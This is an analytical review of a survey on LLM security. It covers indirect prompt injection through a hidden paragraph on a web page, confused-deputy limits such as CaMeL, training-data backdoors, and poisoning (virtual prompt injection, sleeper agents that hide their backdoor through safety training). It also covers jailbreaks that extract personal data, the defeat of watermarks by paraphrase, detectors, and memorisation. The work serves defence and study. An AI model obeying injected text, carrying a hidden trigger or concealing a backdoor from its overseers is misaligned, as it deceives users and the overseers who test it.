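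The argument does not extend to a page that asks for a false account of the candidates' tax plans, because the assistant had no rule against complying. If the company added a rule against obeying web pages, a successful attack would expose an imperfect safeguard, but the assistant was open to the attack before the rule existed. The survey classifies memorisation as a threat for that reason, and it is hard to see why indirect injection should be classified differently.

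### Limits that do not depend on the model

David C recommends that developers treat an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have themselves. Since an LLM will sometimes be tricked, the developer should limit what it can do and enforce those limits with ordinary software that the attacker's text cannot override. David C takes a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an LLM processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading email from strangers would then have no access to tools that the strangers could not use themselves.

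He names work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich (2025) as one of the first major publications on this approach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that their system, CaMeL, expresses the plan for using tools as a program in a restricted form of Python, labels each piece of data by its origin, and checks every use of a tool against a policy before allowing it. CaMeL does not try to make the LLM itself more resistant.

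If the election assistant could also send email, the hidden paragraph could instruct it to send the user's contacts to the stranger. A sandbox only restricts which services a program can reach, so it would allow the message if it allowed email at all. CaMeL could block the message with a policy that forbids sending private data to an address taken from a web page. This check does not depend on recognising the attack's wording, so rewording the attack does not defeat it. The policies need careful writing, though, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes replacing Python with a purpose-built language, because some of Python's features make it difficult to prove that data cannot leak.

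Limits of this kind restrict what the assistant can do but have much less effect on what it says. If the assistant only summarises, it uses no tool that a policy could block, and the user still reads the stranger's recommendation. The limits also make the assistant less useful, because one that loses its privileges on opening a stranger's email cannot do much about what the email asks, even when the request is reasonable. David C accepts that some risk will remain and concludes that an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate that risk. He also recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually need several tries.

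OWASP (2026) similarly advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and restricting what the model may do and what its output can reach. Its list ranks prompt injection first, although recorded incidents alone would not put it in the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that companies fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks become public. That may be true, but recorded incidents would also be few if attackers had so far found easier methods. OWASP describes the list as the work of hundreds of experts, and prompt injection's ranking reflects their judgement more than the incident record.

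### Poisoned training data

The stranger could also use the election page to poison the next model's training data instead of attacking the present assistant. Developers collect training text from the web, so the page may be included. The most studied form of data poisoning is the backdoor, a hidden response that a particular trigger sets off.

The survey illustrates a backdoor with a program that classifies text as positive or negative. An attacker adds training examples that mention James Bond and labels them all "negative", regardless of their sentiment. The program learns that the name predicts the label. It then classifies even an enthusiastic review of a Bond film as negative, while it handles everything else normally. Backdoors are hard to find because a developer who tests the program on ordinary reviews will see nothing wrong.

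Attackers can poison training data to change what a model writes, as well as to flip a classifier's labels. The survey describes work by Manli Shu and colleagues (2023), who used one LLM to generate poisoned examples that made another insert brand names into its answers or refuse ordinary requests with a plausible excuse. Jun Yan and colleagues (2023) poisoned 1% of the examples used to train Alpaca 7B to follow instructions, in an attack they call virtual prompt injection. When a question touched on a chosen subject, the model answered as though the user had added an instruction, such as to describe a certain politician negatively. The method also worked for inserting a chosen phrase into code.

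Yan and colleagues tested two defences. Using ChatGPT to rate the training examples and discarding the poor ones reduced the attack's success considerably. Asking the trained model for an unbiased answer helped only slightly, which is unsurprising because the request has to override behaviour the model has already learned.

Most of the other defences in the survey are poorly suited to virtual prompt injection, in which the trigger can be a whole subject that people discuss in normal language and the output is an essay or a program with no label. One defence, ONION, removes words that make a sentence less fluent, because early backdoors used odd words as triggers. The method that the survey credits with near-perfect results looks for words that occur suspiciously often with one label. IMBERT finds the words that most influence a classification, and reduced some attacks' success by as much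 as 97%. Mozes and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers had tested the defences largely on models the size of BERT, a 2018 model with a few hundred million parameters, and they call the protection of larger models an open problem.

Later results suggest that backdoors are hard to remove. Li and Fung describe BackdoorLLM, a set of tests that covers eight kinds of attack on eight freely available models. Some attacks worked with only 15 to 100 poisoned examples, and existing defences often failed to remove the backdoor. They also report that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models with backdoors that survived safety training, which in some cases taught the model to conceal the backdoor better. Another attack, BadGPT, poisons the scoring model that RLHF uses. The survey classifies poisoning as a threat, but in this case it also creates a vulnerability by introducing a flaw into a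 safeguard.

The survey does not consistently separate prompt injection from training-data poisoning. It lists the virtual prompt injection of Yan and colleagues under poisoning, among the threats. It lists *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini and colleagues, under indirect prompt injection, among the vulnerabilities. That study examines datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the contents. Someone who changes a page after the list appears can plant text or images in every later copy, without defeating a safeguard or giving instructions to a running model. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also blurs the distinction, by treating virtual prompt injection as a form of prompt injection.

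Prompt injection and data poisoning differ in when the hostile text takes effect. An injected instruction acts while the model is reading it and normally stops working when the conversation ends, unless the assistant has saved it to memory. Poisoned text acts during training, and its effect stays in the model. OWASP's current list has separate entries for prompt injection and for data and model poisoning, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* shows. The remedies also differ. Carlini and colleagues propose that whoever compiles a dataset should publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of every item, so that developers can reject anything that has changed since. This would keep a doctored election page out of the training data if the stranger altered it after the hashes were published. It would not help if the hidden paragraph had been there from the start, nor would it protect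 an assistant that opens the page today.

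## False news and leaked personal data: detection, watermarks and private training

Refusals do little to prevent two of the threats in the survey, false news and leaked personal data. A false news story reads like a true one, and the person who requests it need not tell the model that it is false. A model can also repeat a stranger's phone number when nobody asked for it. Developers therefore mainly try to make machine-written text recognisable after it has spread and to keep models from retaining private details.

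### False news and its readers

The survey's evidence on false news comes mostly from two experiments. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) used three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write 20 news stories about the seizure of a North Korean ship. Crowdworkers judged the credibility of these stories and of a New York Times article on the same event. Most found all of them credible, and only the smallest model's stories scored significantly lower than the real article.

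The researchers first picked the best stories by hand. When they repeated the test without this selection, the two larger models still beat the smallest and did about as well as each other. However, the first stage had only 125 people per group, according to the methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, so it could have missed a modest difference between the real article and the imitations.

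Kreps and colleagues also found that reading the stories did little to change people's views on policy. Mozes and colleagues leave this result out, although it bears more directly on the threat than the credibility scores do.

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, gave 697 people a quiz made from 220 tweets on subjects such as vaccines, 5G and climate change. Half came from Twitter users and half from GPT-3, and half of each were false. The participants could not tell which tweets GPT-3 had written. They mostly guessed "human", so they correctly identified 63% of the human tweets but only 37% of GPT-3's.

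They were much better at telling true from false:

| Tweets | Judged correctly, human author | Judged correctly, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 72% | 84% |
| False | 92% | 89% |

GPT-3's clearest advantage over human writers was thus in writing true tweets. Its false tweets misled readers only slightly more often than human ones, and the team left out of the quiz the 22 of 102 attempts in which GPT-3 failed to produce a false tweet. A quiz also puts people on their guard, and this one did not measure whether readers came to believe anything new or would have shared the tweets.

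*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a later experiment, did measure belief. Among people who had read no article, 24.4% agreed with a propaganda article's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original article and 43.5% of those who read a version by GPT-3. This large effect does not necessarily contradict the finding of Kreps and colleagues, who asked about policy views. Those are probably harder to shift than agreement with a claim the reader has just seen argued.

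All three experiments also showed the text directly to readers. A real propagandist has to find an audience first, and making text easier to produce doesn't solve that problem.

### Detectors and false accusations

Software might recognise machine-written text even if readers can't. OpenAI trained a classifier on text from 34 language models and reported its performance as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1. OpenAI's classifier scored 0.97 on text similar to its training data but only 0.66 on a harder set of unfamiliar text.

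OpenAI withdrew its classifier for AI-written text on 20 July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to a notice in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The survey appeared a month later and describes the classifier without mentioning the withdrawal.

OpenAI's AI text classifier caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. Suppose a university ran it on 1,000 essays, of which 100 came from a chatbot. It would flag 26 of those and 81 of the 900 human-written essays, so about three out of four flagged essays would be the students' own work.

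Universities have a reason to want tools that detect LLM-written text, because ordinary plagiarism software looks for copied passages and an LLM usually writes new ones. The survey cites Khalil and Er (2023), who found that ChatGPT's essays tended to get past plagiarism software.

Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) found that detectors commonly mistook non-native writers' English for machine text but judged native writers' English correctly. This is probably because many detectors look for predictable wording. LLMs tend to choose probable words, and so do people writing in a second language with a limited vocabulary.

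DetectGPT, another method in the survey, also relies on predictability. It makes small changes to a text and compares the probabilities that the suspected model assigns to the original and altered versions. The changes usually lower the probability of text the model generated, but may raise or lower that of human text. This is because a model tends to generate wording that it rates as probable. The method needs no separate classifier, but the tester has to guess which model may have produced the text.

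### How a watermark works

A developer can plant a deliberate trace in a model's text instead of looking for accidental ones. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the best-known method. Before the model chooses each word, the software uses the preceding text to split the vocabulary pseudorandomly into "green" words, which make up a share γ, and "red" ones. It then raises the scores of the green words a little. Because the split changes with each word, no word is permanently green and a reader doesn't notice the watermark.

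A stricter version allows only green words, but it can damage the text. *Necessary and Sufficient Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a model that may be unable to write "Obama" after "Barack". The milder version allows a strongly expected word even if it is red.

Anyone who knows how the software makes the splits can repeat them and count the green words, g, in a text of T words. The test compares this count with what unmarked text would contain:

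z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If a 200-word text has no watermark and γ = 0.5, about 100 words should be green. The denominator, which measures the normal variation, is about 7.1. If the detector counts 130 green words, z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. If each word has an independent 50% chance of being green, a count this high occurs in about one text in 75,000.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. A post of 50 words with 33 green ones has nearly the same share but scores only 2.3, and about one unmarked post in 60 would score at least that high. Developers can strengthen the watermark by favouring green words more, though this somewhat reduces the quality of the text.

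The z-test's independence assumption is also imperfect. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which proposes a rival method, reports that the test wrongly flagged 11.2%, 6.8% and 2.4% of 500 unmarked texts at three thresholds, above the theoretical rate each time. Even so, a watermark should be fairer to non-native writers than a detector that looks for predictable wording, because simple English doesn't contain a higher share of green tokens than ornate English.

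The survey reports that paraphrasing defeats watermarks and most other detectors. Suppose a paraphrase of the example leaves a third of the words with their original green lists. About 65% of those words are still green, but only about half of the rest are. The expected number of green words falls to 110 and z to 1.4, which is too low to identify the text as watermarked. Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) also showed that an attacker can make human text look watermarked, for instance to make a company's chatbot appear to have written an offensive passage.

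*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) still uses the scheme as its example in an analysis of watermark detection. The larger change since 2023 is a legal requirement under the European Union's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required companies to label AI content that looks authentic (Constantin, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, 2026).

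Article 50(2) of the Act also requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form. Systems already on the market in August, including most popular chatbots, had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), which also reports that experts reject claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

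The rules should make it easier to recognise text that people publish unaltered from a commercial chatbot. They will be much less effective against a propagandist, who can paraphrase the text or run a downloaded model without a watermark. Ball adds that most readers cannot check for a hidden watermark because they have no access to the detectors.

### What models memorise

Leaked data is a different problem because the harmful text is already in the training set. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested for such leaks by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data. They counted the passage as memorised if the model, choosing the most likely token (a word or word fragment) at each step, exactly reproduced the next 50 tokens, or about 25 words.

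They found three main influences on how much a model memorises. The first is size. Within one family, larger models memorised two to five times as much as smaller ones. The second is duplication. A model is far more likely to reproduce a passage that occurs hundreds of times in its training data than one that occurs once. The third is the length of the prompt. The largest model they studied closely, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, completed 33% of the test passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450. An attacker without the original document would struggle to supply such a long prompt.

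Mozes and colleagues report that OPT 66B and GPT-Neo 6B (their name for GPT-J) correctly complete almost 20% and 60% of sequences from their training sets, respectively. The higher figure overstates how much of its training data GPT-J can recite, because it comes from a sample that Carlini and colleagues deliberately filled with duplicated passages to study trends. They warn that the figure's absolute level is "not particularly important".

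In a random sample of passages from its training data, each 1,000 tokens long, GPT-J completed 7%. GPT-2 XL, which had not trained on that dataset, completed 2%, because some text is easy to predict. The team estimates that at least 1% of the 825-gigabyte dataset is extractable from GPT-J. That is a lot of text, but much of what every model memorised was software licences and code, not private details.

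The most encouraging result, which the survey's figure for OPT also obscures, is that OPT 66B memorised a smaller share of the dataset than the smallest GPT-Neo model, despite having about 500 times as many parameters. Carlini and colleagues could not determine whether this was because OPT's developers had removed duplicates from their training data or because they had used a somewhat different collection of text. A separate comparison does support removing duplicates. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times, a model trained on the original data memorised 3.6%, while one trained on deduplicated data memorised 1.2%. Deduplication did not help with passages repeated more than about 100 times, probably because it missed near-copies.

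These models are all outdated, and their figures cannot be extrapolated directly to today's much larger models. The test also requires the training data, which most commercial developers do not release.

### Training with differential privacy

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on law cases from the European Court of Human Rights, emails from Enron and reviews of health services. To look specifically for leaked personal details, they had each model write about four million tokens from an empty prompt and searched the output for names from the training data.

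Recall is the share of the names at risk that the model revealed, and precision is the share of the names it produced that came from the training data. The higher the precision, the more an attacker can trust the output. On the law cases, GPT-2 Large had a recall of 23% and a precision of 30%.

The team repeated the experiment with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. During training, the software caps the influence of each example and adds random noise. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible outcomes O, the training procedure M must satisfy

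Pr(M(D) in O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) in O) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Lukas and colleagues used ε = 8, which is similar to what Apple and Google have used. The formal guarantee at that level is weak, because one person's record could still make some outcome almost 3,000 (e^8) times more likely. In practice the protection was much stronger than the formal guarantee.

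| Training data (GPT-2 Large) | Recall, ordinary | Recall, private | Precision, ordinary | Precision, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law cases | 23% | 3% | 30% | 3% |
| Enron emails | 7% | 2% | 35% | 12% |
| Health reviews | 14% | 7% | 14% | 8% |

The survey quotes only the law cases, where the method worked best. On the health reviews it merely halved the leak.

Private training also made the model worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it chooses between, rose from 9 to 14 on the law cases. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because the ordinary model gained some of its accuracy by remembering personal details. When the team masked those details in the ordinary model's output, its perplexity was also 14.

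Differential privacy hides the contribution of a single record, but it may not protect a fact that appears in many. If ten colleagues mention in their emails that Jane Doe has cancer, the method can conceal whether any one of them wrote about it while the model still reveals the diagnosis. Software can prevent this by removing personal details before training, but only the details it recognises. Lukas and colleagues cite a test on clinical records in which such software found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers.

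The survey describes another approach by Aly Kassem (2023) that rewards a model for rewording its training data instead of repeating it. This may help with copyright, but the reworded text can still reveal personal data such as an address.

Leaks of personal data can also fit the survey's loop. When Haoran Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for people's email addresses and phone numbers, it refused, but it gave some of them after a jailbreak. Bing Chat supplied such details without a jailbreak, probably because it looked them up on the web, so it may not have relied on memorised data or a broken safeguard.

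Failed detectors should fit the loop equally well. A paraphrase that removes a watermark exploits a flaw in a prevention measure. This meets Mozes and colleagues' definition of a vulnerability, but they discuss it only under prevention. The false accusations fit nowhere in the scheme, because they harm someone new, the student who wrote the essay without help, rather than bringing back the original threat.

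### The survey's two forecasts

Drawing on work by Hannah Kirk and others (2023), Mozes and colleagues expect problems from LLMs tailored to individual users, including dependence on chatbots, loss of privacy, exclusion of people who cannot pay, and political polarisation. They also expect that text nobody can distinguish from human writing will erode trust in digital media. This could happen without personalisation, but personalisation could make it worse.

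The phishing trial at the German university showed that tailoring messages helps scammers, but it measured clicks on links, not changes in political opinion. The propaganda experiment suggests that persuasion may not require tailoring, since GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points even though everyone read the same kind of text.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) studies conversations rather than articles and cites two earlier studies. One found that larger models bring diminishing returns for single political messages, which counts against persuasion growing steadily with model size. The other found that dialogues with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Conversations adapt to the person, so this second result supports the survey's view that such systems can have real influence, though here the influence was beneficial.

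The closest evidence on trust comes from the Twitter quiz. Participants rated their ability to recognise AI text at about 2.7 out of 5 before the quiz and 1.7 after it. Spitale and colleagues speculate that people faced with a mass of confusing information may give up assessing it. The quiz took place in a single sitting, so it cannot show a lasting fall in trust. But participants were already more likely to disbelieve true tweets than to believe false ones. They accepted 8% of the false tweets written by humans and rejected 28% of the true ones.
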